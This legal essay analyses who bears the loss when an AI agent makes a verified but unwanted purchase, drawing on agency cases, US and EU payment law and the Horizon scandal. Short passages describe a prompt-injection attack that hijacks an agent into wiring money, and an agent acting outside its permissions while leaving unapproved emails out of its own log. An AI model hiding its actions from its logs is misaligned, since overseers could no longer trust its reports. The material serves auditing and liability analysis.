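Quoine's main defense was that the two customers had made a mistake. Singapore law cancels a contract if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. A more flexible rule may help the mistaken side if the other side merely should have known, but only if the other side also behaved unconscionably. These rules were hard to apply because nobody at B2C2 learned of the trades until the next morning.

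Four of the five judges held that the court should consider what the programmer, or whoever was running the program, knew from the writing of the code until the programs made the contract. The time after the code was written matters because someone might discover that a program is profiting from other people's errors and leave it running. The question was therefore whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept the fallback price, and had set out to profit from such mistakes.

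The evidence suggested otherwise. Boonen had included the price mainly to keep the program running and protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, and had lowered it from "a very high number" to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. The majority also held that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract.

At 6:15 on the morning after the trades, Boonen emailed Quoine under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown." The majority thought the email came too late to show what Boonen knew when the programs made the contracts, but Lord Mance, who dissented, considered it the most revealing document in the case. Mance, who wrote that "computers are outworkers, not overlords," would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew what was happening could have seen the trades as anything but the result of a major error. If not, he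 would have let a court cancel them, as long as this did not harm innocent third parties.

Mance's test is applied after the trades, but it doesn't depend on anything that happened later. Prices on other exchanges were normal when the programs traded, and it made no difference to Mance whether the imaginary trader learned this before, during or after the sale. The test is therefore compatible with the rule that a tribunal judges an agent's authority as of the moment it acted. The majority objected that the parties had chosen to trade without a last look. They had not bargained for a right to "review, confirm or invalidate" what their programs did, and the majority saw no reason for a court to supply one. An airline could make the same argument against a traveler who signed a mandate and left.

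Mance also raised a question of authority that nobody had argued. The exchange had spent roughly 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of a customer who owned about 13.5, because its software did not check whether customers had enough to cover such trades. Mance thought the exchange could not have had actual authority to spend bitcoin the customer did not own, and doubted that it had apparent authority either. If the customer had made this argument, the case might have been about what an automated system may do for its principal, as well as what the seller's programmer knew.

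The majority's method depends on the programs being deterministic. Boonen chose the price of 10 bitcoin, so a court could ask why. Nobody wrote code telling a language model to choose a 60-minute connection in Miami, so asking about its developers' intentions would probably reveal little. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own." The method is easier to apply to what people learn after an agent's release. If a supplier knew from complaints that its agent kept booking connections that travelers missed, and did nothing, a tribunal could hold that knowledge against it.

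### Why the results differ

A court's approach depends largely on what the parties owed each other. King had agreed to act for Bankerd, so the Maryland court began with what Bankerd wanted. B2C2 had no duty to look after its trading counterparties, so the Singapore court began with what B2C2 knew. A disputed purchase by an AI agent involves both kinds of relationship. The traveler's dispute with the agent's supplier resembles Bankerd's complaint about King, although software owes no duty of loyalty. The traveler's dispute with the airline resembles the Singapore case. The traveler could therefore win against the supplier and still lose to the airline.

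The risk of criminal punishment explains much of *Van Buren* and part of *Perplexity*. If purpose decided whether someone had committed a crime, people could face prison for violating a workplace policy or website terms they had never read. The CFAA's definitions also apply in civil lawsuits like Amazon's, so courts' caution about prison also limits what companies can win from each other. A dispute only over who pays for a $780 ticket gives courts no similar reason to ignore purpose.

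Courts are also more willing to look behind a permission when doing so doesn't harm anyone who relied on it. Virginia Bankerd had already sold the house, but her husband sued King for money, so the ruling did not affect the buyer. Canceling the trades in Singapore meant taking bitcoin back from B2C2, and traders on an exchange generally rely on completed trades being final. B2C2's software had resold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before the reversal, although nobody argued that this should prevent cancellation. Mance would have looked for actual harm to third parties in each case, while the majority gave more weight to certainty for everyone.

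How extreme the result was only partly explains these rulings. The court held King liable when Bankerd received nothing for his share of the house, but the trades in Singapore stood even though the price was 250 times the normal one. An extreme result is evidence, but what it proves depends on the legal question. A gift of a house strongly suggests that the owner never authorized it. The price of 10 bitcoin strongly suggests that something had gone wrong, but not that Boonen had planned to profit from it. Only under Mance's test would the price have come close to deciding the case by itself.

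The Miami ticket would fare differently under each approach:

| Approach | Question about the Miami ticket | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| *King v. Bankerd* | Did the traveler intend to let the agent buy a ticket like this? | Unclear without more evidence about the request |
| *Van Buren*, majority | Could the agent properly enter the parts of the booking system it used? | Yes, so there was no crime |
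| *Quoine*, majority | Did the airline know, or should it have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept this ticket, and did it try to profit from that? | No, because some passengers would make the connection and might choose it to save money |
| *Quoine*, Lord Mance | Would any reasonable person see at once that the purchase was a fundamental error? | No, because a tight connection is a risk that some travelers accept |

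Some of these answers would change if the ticket left only ten minutes to connect in Miami. No passenger could make that connection, so a tribunal could infer without further evidence that the traveler had not authorized the purchase. Mance's reasonable person would see an error at once. The majority's test would still require proof of what the airline knew, but an airline that kept selling the connection would find it hard to argue that it thought travelers wanted it.

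## Who bears the loss when a verified action was unauthorized

A ruling that the traveler never authorized the Miami ticket would not decide who loses the $780. The airline has the money, a bank or card issuer sent it, and neither chose the flight. US law often lets both rely on a check that the purchase passed, even if the agent lacked authority. Goodwin regards the user's position against the bank as largely settled. Someone who hands over credentials to a person or an AI agent is responsible for what follows, unless they had told the bank that the permission had ended or the bank breached its own security procedures. The user's claim against the company that supplied the agent remains open.

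### Bank transfers under Article 4A

The plainest version of this rule is in Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every US state has adopted in nearly the same form. Article 4A covers wire transfers and commercial payment orders. Suppose the traveler's employer is buying the ticket, and its AI agent instructs the company's bank to wire $780 to the airline.

New York's current text took effect on June 3, 2026. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 4-A-202. Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025), a court would ask four questions:

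1. Did the customer authorize the order, or does agency law bind the customer to it anyway? If so, the customer pays. Apparent authority can be enough.
2. If not, had the bank and the customer agreed on a security procedure to verify that orders really come from the customer? A password combined with a code from a small device would be one.
3. Was the procedure commercially reasonable? A judge considers the customer's stated wishes, the size, type and frequency of its usual orders, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use.
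4. Did the bank accept the order in good faith, meet its obligations under the procedure, and follow any recorded instruction restricting which orders it may accept? The bank has to prove this.

If the answers to questions 2 to 4 are all yes, the order counts as the customer's "whether or not authorized." The law also deems a procedure reasonable if the customer chose it after turning down a reasonable one and agreed in a record to be bound. The bank can't use its standard terms to escape the duty of good faith.

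Before the 2026 amendments, an agreement restricting the bank had to be "written," the wording that appears in the West Virginia Legislature's *§46-4A-202. Authorized and verified payment orders*. New York now accepts an agreement "evidenced by a record," which can be electronic. It also now requires the bank to comply only with its own obligations under the security procedure, not the whole procedure, so a customer's failure to do its part should not count against the bank.

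A signed mandate would presumably qualify as a recorded instruction if the bank had received it in time to act on it. A bank that knew of the $900 limit and wired $1,400 would fail the fourth question. But the employer gave no instruction about connections, and the bank saw only a payment to an airline. If the bank followed a reasonable procedure, the employer pays for the Miami ticket, even if a court would hold that the agent had no authority to buy it.

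### When the loss moves back to the bank

Even then, the customer has two ways to avoid paying under Public.Law's *Section 4-A-203. Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders*. The bank may have expressly agreed, in a record, to limit what it will enforce. Otherwise, the customer must prove that the order was not caused, directly or indirectly, by anyone in either of these groups:

- people whom the customer had at any time "entrusted" with duties concerning payment orders or the security procedure
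- people who gained access to the customer's transmitting facilities, or who got information that helped them breach the procedure from a source the customer controlled

It doesn't matter how an intruder got the information or whether the customer was careless. A company therefore bears the loss if a thief steals its password from its own office, but not if it can prove that the thief broke in entirely through the bank's systems.

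How this applies to a customer's own AI agent is a matter of inference. The section concerns what a "person" caused, and software is not a legal person. Read literally, that might let the company recover the price of the Miami ticket by arguing that no person chose it. A court would probably reject this argument, because accepting it would make banks cover losses caused by their customers' software. The court could easily do so by relying on the words "directly or indirectly". The company entrusted payment duties to both the employee who connected the agent to its account and the supplier that runs the agent on its behalf, and both helped cause the order.

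The case is harder when an attacker hijacks the agent, for example by planting instructions on a web page that cause it to wire the attacker money. The attacker had no duties to the company and never learned a password. The bank would argue that anyone who controls the agent has gained access to the company's transmitting facilities. The company would reply that writing text on a public page isn't access. The bank has the better argument, since the section makes the customer bear the risk of weaknesses on its own side, regardless of fault. If that argument failed, the bank could also point to the employee who connected the agent.

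### Ninety-three wires in one morning and early afternoon

A bank can follow the agreed procedure and still bear the loss from an unauthorized transfer. *Experi-Metal, Inc. v. Comerica Bank*, decided in 2011 by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, concerned a Michigan supplier of metal parts to carmakers. On January 22, 2009, the company's controller, Keith Maslowski, followed a link in an email that seemed to come from Comerica and entered his login details and the code from his security token.

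Over the next six and a half hours, a criminal used these to send 93 wires totaling $1,901,269, mostly to accounts in places such as Russia and Estonia. The two company accounts that could send wires had together held only about $546,000, so the criminal moved over $5.6 million between accounts. This included $5 million that Comerica allowed to be overdrawn from an employee savings account that had started the day empty.

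At about 11:30 a.m., J.P. Morgan Chase phoned Comerica about six suspicious wires. Comerica called Experi-Metal, learned that the company had sent none, and flagged its accounts at 12:24 p.m. But Comerica did not end the criminal's session until 2:05, and the criminal entered fifteen more wires in the meantime. Comerica stopped or recovered all but one of these, a wire for $49,300 that an employee had released. The total unrecovered loss was $561,399.

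The court decided most of the legal questions in the bank's favor. It had already found that the parties had agreed on a security procedure and that the procedure was commercially reasonable. After a trial, Judge Patrick Duggan found that Maslowski had authority to send wires and that Comerica had complied with the procedure. Section 4A-203 did not help the company, because the criminal got the login details from one of its employees.

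The remaining issue was good faith, which requires both honesty and "the observance of reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing." Nobody suggested that Comerica's staff were dishonest, but the bank had to show what standards applied to a bank responding to this kind of attack and that it had met them. It offered no usable evidence. Judge Duggan held that its expert lacked the experience to give an opinion on online wire fraud. Experi-Metal's expert hadn't proved that banks of Comerica's size screened for fraud in 2009, but this counted against Comerica because it had the burden of proof. Duggan added that he was inclined to think a bank dealing fairly with its customer would have stopped the wires earlier.

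The bank therefore lost partly for lack of proof, and another bank with a better expert might have won. The decision still helps show what an AI agent's payments would have to look like before a bank was at risk. Duggan listed the number and speed of the orders, the overdraft in an account that normally held nothing, the company's short history of wires, the unusual destinations, and the bank's knowledge of phishing attacks. A malfunctioning agent could produce several of these signs, for example by buying the same ticket ninety times. A single $780 payment to an airline has none of them. The good-faith requirement may protect a customer whose agent malfunctions this conspicuously, but it offers little protection against a single poor choice.

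### Letters of credit

International trade has long similarly separated payment from disputes over the goods. In a letter of credit, the buyer's bank promises to pay the seller if the seller presents certain documents, such as an invoice, a shipping company's receipt for the cargo and an inspector's certificate. The bank examines only the documents. If they appear to meet the letter's terms, the bank must pay and the buyer must reimburse it, even if the buyer insists that the goods are bad. The buyer can then sue the seller under the contract of sale.

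Fraud is the main exception. In *Sztejn v. J. Henry Schroder Banking Corporation* (1941), a buyer alleged that a seller had filled crates with cow hair and rubbish and obtained shipping documents that described the contents as bristles. A New York court, assuming the allegations were true, let the buyer's suit to block payment continue. Article 5 of the Uniform Commercial Code now allows a court to stop payment for material fraud, under strict conditions. It also protects certain innocent parties who have already paid against the documents, and lets a bank acting in good faith pay despite the buyer's allegation.

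The verifier of a mandate works much like the bank clerk who examines the documents. Checking only documents suits importers because they can sue a seller who ships bad goods for breach of contract. The airline in the Miami example broke no contract. It sold a real 60-minute connection and described it accurately, so the fraud exception would not apply, and a later suit against the airline would probably fail too. Importers also know that the bank checks only documents, and they can demand an inspector's certificate to cover quality. A traveler who approves a mandate on a phone may not realize how little the software will check.

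### Debit cards and Regulation E

If the traveler instead buys the ticket personally, with a debit card from a US bank, Regulation E applies, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer made it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

That definition may not protect the traveler even if a tribunal finds that actual authority was missing. It excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave a card, code or other means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized. Under the official commentary, a consumer who gives someone access and authority is "fully liable" when that person exceeds the authority.

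An AI agent is not such a person, because the regulation defines a person as a human being or an organization. But the traveler still pays, whether the traveler made the payment using software or the supplier made it with access that the traveler provided. The traveler could argue that a consumer has not "furnished" a token issued specially for the agent, and the point is unsettled. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a report by the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, calls it unclear at best whether the exclusion covers AI agents.

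According to the Consumer Bankers Association, a consumer is liable for at most $50 of an unauthorized transfer if they report it within two days of discovering it, and at most $500 if they report it later but within 60 days. The bank also has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorized, and European payment law likewise puts the burden of proof on the payment provider. If the exclusion applies, the traveler gets none of this protection and loses the full $780.

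FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an article by a US law firm, describes a more ordinary case in which a consumer asks an agent for a replacement filter and the agent buys the wrong one at double the price. The firm considers this a gap in Regulation E, whose drafters assumed that a consumer either authorized a payment or did not. They did not provide for a consumer who authorized the agent's access but not the purchase.

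The regulation's rule on notice could also surprise people, because it requires them to notify the bank. A traveler who stops trusting the agent might instead switch off its permission to pay in the supplier's app. If the supplier's software failed to pass the change on and the agent bought another ticket, the bank could argue that the traveler had never notified it.

### Credit cards and Regulation Z

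Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, starts with almost the same definition. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, use is unauthorized only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. State law determines whether the authority existed. The cardholder's liability for unauthorized use is at most $50, but cardholders must pay when a coworker they allowed to use the card exceeds that permission, and the same rule probably applies to an AI agent.

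The traveler probably owes $780 if their own agent books the hour in Miami. If a thief instead orders a ticket online using only the numbers printed on the traveler's card, the traveler owes nothing, not even the $50, because the issuer had no way to identify who was using the card.

A traveler who paid by credit card has two further arguments. The first is that the charge is a billing error, because the traveler did not accept the service or the airline did not deliver it as agreed. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, the traveler must write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. The issuer then has two complete billing cycles, but no more than 90 days, to investigate and decide. Meanwhile, the traveler may withhold the disputed amount, and the issuer may not report it as delinquent.

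The argument fits the Miami ticket poorly. The airline was ready to deliver, and a complaint about the quality of a service that the consumer accepted is not a billing error. The regulation's example of a refusal involves goods that did not comply with the contract, and this ticket did comply, which weakens any claim the traveler could make to have refused it on first seeing it. The regulation also mentions acceptance by the consumer's "designee," and the airline could argue that the agent was the traveler's designee and accepted the ticket at checkout. That would be a new use of the word, and state law decides what counts as acceptance.

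The other argument is that a cardholder may raise against the issuer any claim or defense, apart from tort claims, that they have against the merchant. The cardholder must first try in good faith to settle with the merchant. In most cases, the purchase must also exceed $50 and have taken place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of home. State law determines where an online purchase took place. A $780 ticket exceeds the minimum, but the traveler must already have a claim or defense against the airline to raise it against the issuer. The traveler would have to show that the agent's lack of authority prevented a binding contract, and the airline would answer that it reasonably relied on a signed mandate. If that reliance establishes apparent authority, this argument fails too.

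In practice, the traveler may do better than this suggests. An issuer may correct a disputed charge without investigating. If it investigates but misses the deadline, it generally has to credit the account, and it cannot take the money back even if better evidence turns up later. Goodwin expects consumers who simply dislike an agent's choice to describe it as a failure of acceptance or delivery. When such a dispute succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss through a chargeback, in which the card network takes the payment back from the merchant's side.

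### What Visa and Mastercard add

According to the Consumer Bankers Association, the card networks have voluntarily adopted rules that go beyond federal law, so cardholders pay nothing for unauthorized transactions, not even the $50 the law allows. This helps the traveler only if the network considers the purchase unauthorized.

Visa now has explicit rules for purchases by agents. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates them to April 18, 2026. According to FBT Gibbons, they require identity verification and the use of a special token, while Mastercard's public processing rules did not mention agents as of April. Mastercard instead sets requirements through its agent payment products, so the outcome of a Mastercard dispute over an agent's purchase has to be inferred from rules written for other kinds of transactions.

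Visa's rules, as quoted in TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, make the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction." Under that wording, the Miami ticket is the traveler's own purchase. The rules also require the provider to obtain defined instructions from the cardholder, so the traveler would have grounds to complain if the provider had not recorded the $900 limit. But in this case the provider recorded everything the traveler asked for.

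TinyFish found no dispute category for agent purchases in either network's public guides. The traveler's bank must therefore fit the complaint into an existing category, and its choice can change who bears the loss. The payment processor Worldpay explains in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that the card issuer generally bears the risk of fraud when an agent has authenticated properly and used a valid token. The bank may therefore bear the loss if it treats the Miami ticket as fraud, while the airline may bear it if the bank treats the ticket as a service that was not provided as agreed.

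An order confirmation may also be gone before a dispute is decided if the issuer does not request it early. According to TinyFish, Visa requires order confirmations to be kept for 120 days. Under Regulation Z, however, a decision could come about 180 days after the purchase, since a traveler might receive the first statement after a month, dispute the charge 60 days later, and then wait up to 90 days.

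### The $780 ticket by each route

Some agents may not use cards or banks. Coinbase's x402 protocol lets an agent pay with stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. FBT Gibbons notes that these payments settle instantly and that x402 provides no right to a chargeback. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze or reverse a transfer, but usually only at the request of a court or the police.

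The table covers the case where a tribunal has found the Miami ticket unauthorized as between the traveler and the agent, and the airline refuses a refund.

| How the buyer paid | What decides the matter | Who is out $780 |
|---|---|---|
| Company wire | The bank followed a reasonable procedure in good faith | The employer |
| Letter of credit, if anyone used one for a flight | The airline's documents matched the terms | The buyer |
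| Debit card | The traveler gave the agent access to the account | Probably the traveler |
| Credit card, disputed as unauthorized | The traveler gave the agent authority to use the card | Probably the traveler |
| Credit card, disputed as not accepted or not delivered as agreed | Whether the issuer accepts the argument | The traveler if it does not, usually the airline if it does |
| Stablecoin through x402 | No dispute procedure exists | The traveler |

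The company that supplied the agent does not appear in the last column, partly because of how card payments work. TinyFish's *Four Stories About the Same Purchase* reports that, under Visa's rulebook, the provider supplies the token and the instructions but plays no part in authorizing, clearing or settling the payment. A chargeback moves money between the merchant's side and the issuer's side, so it does not involve the company whose software chose the flight.

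### Recovering the money from the agent's supplier

The traveler can still bring a claim against the supplier. Goodwin notes that a provider's compliance with the network rules doesn't prevent a customer from suing it for breach of contract or for exceeding the delegated authority. The finding about authority matters here because the supplier, unlike the bank, can't defend itself just by showing that it followed a procedure. How much the finding matters depends on whether the supplier promised in its terms of service to follow the traveler's instructions or only to stay within the mandate's constraints, which the Miami ticket met.

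Participants at a Consumer Bankers Association symposium thought that consumers might also bring tort or product liability claims, or complain of unfair or deceptive practices if a supplier did not disclose whose interests its agent served. They doubted that many people would sue over small sums. Few travelers would spend $3,000 on a lawyer to recover $780, and most online services have terms that send disputes to arbitration and rule out class actions.

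A merchant that loses a chargeback may be in a stronger position. Goodwin expects large merchants to make agent companies accept this risk by contract, while smaller ones will often lack the bargaining power. An airline could therefore pass the $780 on to the agent company, but a small hotel might have to absorb the loss when an agent books a room for the wrong purpose.

The supplier is also the only realistic source of compensation for anything beyond the fare. If the traveler misses the flight to Denver, pays $200 for a hotel in Miami and buys another ticket the next morning for $350, a successful card dispute over the original booking would return at most the $780. The agent's choice also caused the other $550 in losses, which neither the bank nor the airline promised to cover.

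## Treating a passed check as a rebuttable presumption of authority

If the traveler tries to recover the price of the Miami ticket from the agent's supplier, the supplier will answer that the purchase passed every check. The tribunal then needs a rule for how much weight to give a pass. A pass could end the case or be one piece of evidence among many. A rebuttable presumption is a middle option, which treats a fact as established until the other side produces enough evidence against it.

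### Four effects a pass could have

Someone who relies on an agent's authority usually has to prove it, so suppose the supplier starts with that burden. Lawyers divide the burden of proof in two. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The burden of production, which is lighter, requires a party to offer some evidence on a point or lose that point without further argument.

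A passed check could have any of these effects:

- **Conclusive proof.** The pass establishes authority, and the tribunal ignores evidence against it. Article 4A comes close to this for bank wires.
- **A presumption that shifts the burden of persuasion.** The traveler has to prove that the agent probably lacked authority.
- **A presumption that shifts only the burden of production.** The traveler has to produce some evidence that the agent lacked authority. The presumption then disappears and the supplier must prove authority after all, although the tribunal may still weigh the pass as evidence.
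- **Ordinary evidence.** The tribunal gives the pass whatever weight it seems to deserve.

In US courts, a rebuttable presumption may shift the burden of persuasion or only the burden of production. In federal civil cases, under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a presumption shifts only the burden of production unless a statute or another rule provides otherwise. In California, a presumption shifts the burden of persuasion if it serves some public policy, and only the burden of production if its sole aim is to simplify the trial.

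The choice would affect the Miami dispute as follows:

| Effect of the pass | The traveler objects but offers no evidence | The evidence is evenly balanced | A saved message asks for at least two hours in Miami |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusive proof | Authorized | Authorized | Authorized |
| Shifts the burden of persuasion | Authorized | Authorized | Unauthorized |
| Shifts only the burden of production | Authorized | Unauthorized | Unauthorized |
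| Ordinary evidence | Depends on how convincing the pass is | Unauthorized | Unauthorized |

The two presumptions give different results only when the evidence is balanced, so the choice between them matters in the Miami case, which is close on the facts given so far.

### How often the presumption would be right

A presumption makes sense if the presumed fact is usually true in the cases where someone invokes it. An invented example shows why this is harder to judge than it looks. Suppose agents make 10,000 purchases that pass every check, and 100 of them are unwanted. Principals dispute 60 of those, along with 140 purchases they wanted at the time but now regret. For simplicity, assume that every unwanted purchase was unauthorized and every wanted one was authorized.

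| | Disputed | Not disputed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Wanted | 140 | 9,760 | 9,900 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The tribunal sees only the 200 verified purchases that were disputed, and 30% of those were unwanted, even though the supplier could truthfully tell it that 99% of all verified purchases were wanted. The rates differ because principals dispute 60% of unwanted purchases and only about 1.4% of wanted ones, so a dispute is evidence that the purchase was unwanted.

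Using the wrong starting figure could make a tribunal reject a good claim. Suppose the traveler shows a history of booking long connections, and that such evidence is five times as common in well-founded disputes as in disputes that come from regret. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by five:

- Among disputed purchases, the odds that the purchase was unwanted start at 60 to 140. They rise to 300 to 140, a probability of about 68%.
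- Among all verified purchases, the odds start at 100 to 9,900. They rise to 500 to 9,900, a probability of about 5%.

The traveler should probably win, but a tribunal that started from the 99% figure would think the claim almost hopeless.

In this example, a tribunal with no other evidence would still do better to assume authority, since that is right in 70% of disputes. This supports a presumption, but not a conclusive one. How well a rebuttable presumption works depends on what evidence the parties can get. Suppose that with good records, principals rebut it in 80% of well-founded disputes and 10% of the others, and that these rates fall to 20% and 5% when records are poor.

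| Rule | Well-founded disputes rejected | Regret disputes upheld | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pass is conclusive | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| The principal always wins | 0 | 140 | 140 |
| Rebuttable, with good records | 12 | 14 | 26 |
| Rebuttable, with poor records | 48 | 7 | 55 |

With poor records, the rebuttable presumption is hardly better than a conclusive one, and nearly all the errors fall on principals.

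People will also respond to the rule. If disputes became easy to win, principals might dispute 560 purchases out of regret instead of 140. Even with good records, the tribunal would uphold 56 of those disputes along with 48 well-founded ones, so most successful claims would be bad. Hindsight bias could increase the number of bad claims that succeed. This risk is the best argument for requiring some real evidence from the principal, and for monitoring the share of disputes that are well-founded as people get used to the rule.

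### The European rule on recorded payments

European payment law gives the record of a payment less weight than a presumption would. Article 72 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive (2015) applies when a customer denies having authorized a payment. The provider, usually a bank, must prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately, and that no technical fault affected it. Even then, its record that someone used the customer's card or banking app is "in itself not necessarily" enough to prove that the customer authorized the payment.

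The word "necessarily" lets a tribunal find the record convincing in a particular case, but no rule requires it to. In terms of the four effects, the record is ordinary evidence, and the bank keeps the burden of persuasion.

A new Payment Services Regulation will replace this article. In the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the compromise text from April, the matching provision is Article 55. It makes three changes that bear on AI agents:

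- The bank must prove that the payment was authorized, where Article 72 required it to prove authentication. Authentication shows that the right credentials were used, while authorization means that the payer consented.
- The text now covers strong customer authentication, which combines two independent proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint. Passing this stricter check is not necessarily enough either.
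- Before concluding that the customer authorized the payment, the bank must invite the customer to describe the events leading up to it, and must take the answer into account. It may not treat silence alone as an admission, or expect information that the customer could not reasonably have.

The regulation also puts the burden of proof on intermediaries for their own part of a payment. A payment initiation service provider is a company that starts payments from a customer's account at another institution. If the customer disputes such a payment, the provider must prove that it was authorized "within its sphere of competence." The customer's bank generally refunds an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day and can then recover the money from the provider if the provider was liable. An AI agent's supplier licensed as such a provider would have to prove this from its own records,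 instead of leaving the customer to find them.

The Miami ticket might still count as authorized. Article 49 defines authorization as the payer's consent, given in a form the payer and the provider have agreed on. If the traveler had agreed with the bank that a signed mandate counts as consent to any payment within its limits, the bank could prove consent by producing the mandate. The traveler would reply that they consented only to a usable ticket. The bank has the stronger argument, because the article concerns consent to the payment, not whether the purchase was sensible. Europe's rule is therefore a good model for who must prove what, but it does not require the mandate to be read in light of its purpose.

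The regulation is not yet law. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on October 29, 2026, by 27 votes to none. As of early November, Parliament still had to hold its second reading, though the chair of the responsible committee had said in May that she would recommend accepting the text unamended. The rules will start to apply between 18 and 21 months after publication, according to the Italian news report *Ue* (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor). Until then, Article 72 remains the model for national law. The article numbers in the new text could still change.

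### The English presumption that computers work

A presumption that looks weak can still do great harm, as one did in England. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been working properly before they relied on its records. The Law Commission, the official body that recommends law reform, proposed repeal in 1997 because it considered the requirement burdensome and thought most computer errors were either easy to detect or caused by entering the wrong data. Parliament repealed the section, and the courts fell back on an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

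This presumption shifts only the burden of production. A defendant has to raise some evidence of a fault, and the prosecution must then prove that the computer was reliable. The prosecution still has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, sometimes showed money missing from branches when none was. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in those branches, mostly of theft, fraud or false accounting. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions. Defendants needed records of Horizon's faults to cast doubt on it, but Fujitsu held those records, and the Post Office failed to disclose material that would have helped the defense. Before Seema Misra's trial in 2010, her lawyers repeatedly sought more Horizon data and argued that she could not have a fair trial without it. The judge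 let the trial go ahead, and Misra went to prison while pregnant.

The burden of proof could fall on the person running the branch in civil cases too. Lee Castleton, whose branch showed a shortfall of about £25,000, had signed accounts based on Horizon's figures. In 2007 the High Court held that Castleton had to show that these accounts were wrong. Castleton, who had no lawyer, lost and owed about £321,000 in legal costs. A signed mandate could put a traveler in a similar position if the agent's software drafted it and the supplier holds the only evidence of what the traveler asked for.

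In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and in 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. That court blamed the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose evidence, so the presumption was only part of the cause. But the presumption required defendants to produce evidence of a fault, and those failures kept that evidence from them. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

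Reform of the presumption has been slower. In 2020 a group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, proposed that anyone relying on a computer's records should first disclose its known errors, security problems and changes. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on changing the rule for criminal cases. It suggested that a new rule cover evidence generated by software, but not ordinary digital material such as text messages and photographs. When the call for evidence closed that April, the presumption was still in force and the government had not settled on a replacement.

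In the UK, *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017) already treats a payment as authorized only if the payer consented to it. It also contains a version of Article 72, so a British bank's record that a card was used is not necessarily enough to prove that the payer authorized the payment.

### What logs can and cannot prove

Better records would reduce the danger, but some questions stay open no matter how good the cryptography is. According to Zhao (2026) in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a checkable claim about an agent must name the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The possible verdicts are supported, contradicted and undecidable.

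Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The claim becomes checkable when it is narrowed to say that every such email sent with an attachment in March 2026 fell within a permission that a person had approved beforehand. The permission must name the recipient and contain the attachment's hash. The agent, a server that issues permissions, and a mail gateway that every external email must pass through each keep records.

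| Email | What the records contain | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Summary for an approved recipient | All three records agree on the recipient and the attachment | Complied |
| Email to a press address | The agent logged a confirmation in its chat window, but the server's complete log has no permission | Violated the policy |
| Email during a storage migration | No permission, but the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable |
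| Email missing from the agent's log | The gateway delivered it from the agent's account, which people may also use | Undecidable |

The email to the press address is enough to contradict the firm's claim. Supporting the claim requires showing that no unapproved email is missing from the records. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories, one in which the agent sent only approved emails and another in which it also sent an unapproved email and left it out of its log. If the available records are the same in both, no one can tell from them which history happened.

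Signatures and hashes do not solve the problem, since they protect only the entries that someone wrote down. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers omitted or fabricated entries in an agent's log 28 times. A hash chain over the agent's own log exposed none of these changes, while a separate log kept outside the agent's software exposed all 28.

The same argument applies to the Miami ticket. Whether the traveler wrote, "Never give me less than two hours in Miami," or wrote nothing about connections, the agent could draft the same mandate, the airline could sign the same order, and every receipt could record a success. These documents are excellent evidence that the traveler approved a $900 limit and that the ticket cost $780. But they cannot show whether the traveler gave the instruction about Miami, so they cannot settle whether the agent had actual authority. The conversation could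 settle it, but if only the supplier keeps the conversation, a message could go missing without invalidating any signature.

A confirmation can also prove less than it appears to. In Zhao's example, the chat window recorded that someone using the employee's account had confirmed the email, but not that the employee had granted the permission the policy required. Even a proper permission would not show what the employee understood. Zhao's method excludes human intent, legal responsibility, and rules that depend on the meaning of a text, such as a ban on disclosing identifying information.

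Zhao also asks who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the relevant information. A rule on the burden of proof answers that question, and Horizon suggests that the party responsible for keeping the record should bear it.

### A presumption for agent mandates

A presumption therefore seems suited to disputes between the principal and the agent's supplier. A statute, a card network's rules or a contract could create it, although a supplier drafting its own version might be tempted to make it conclusive.

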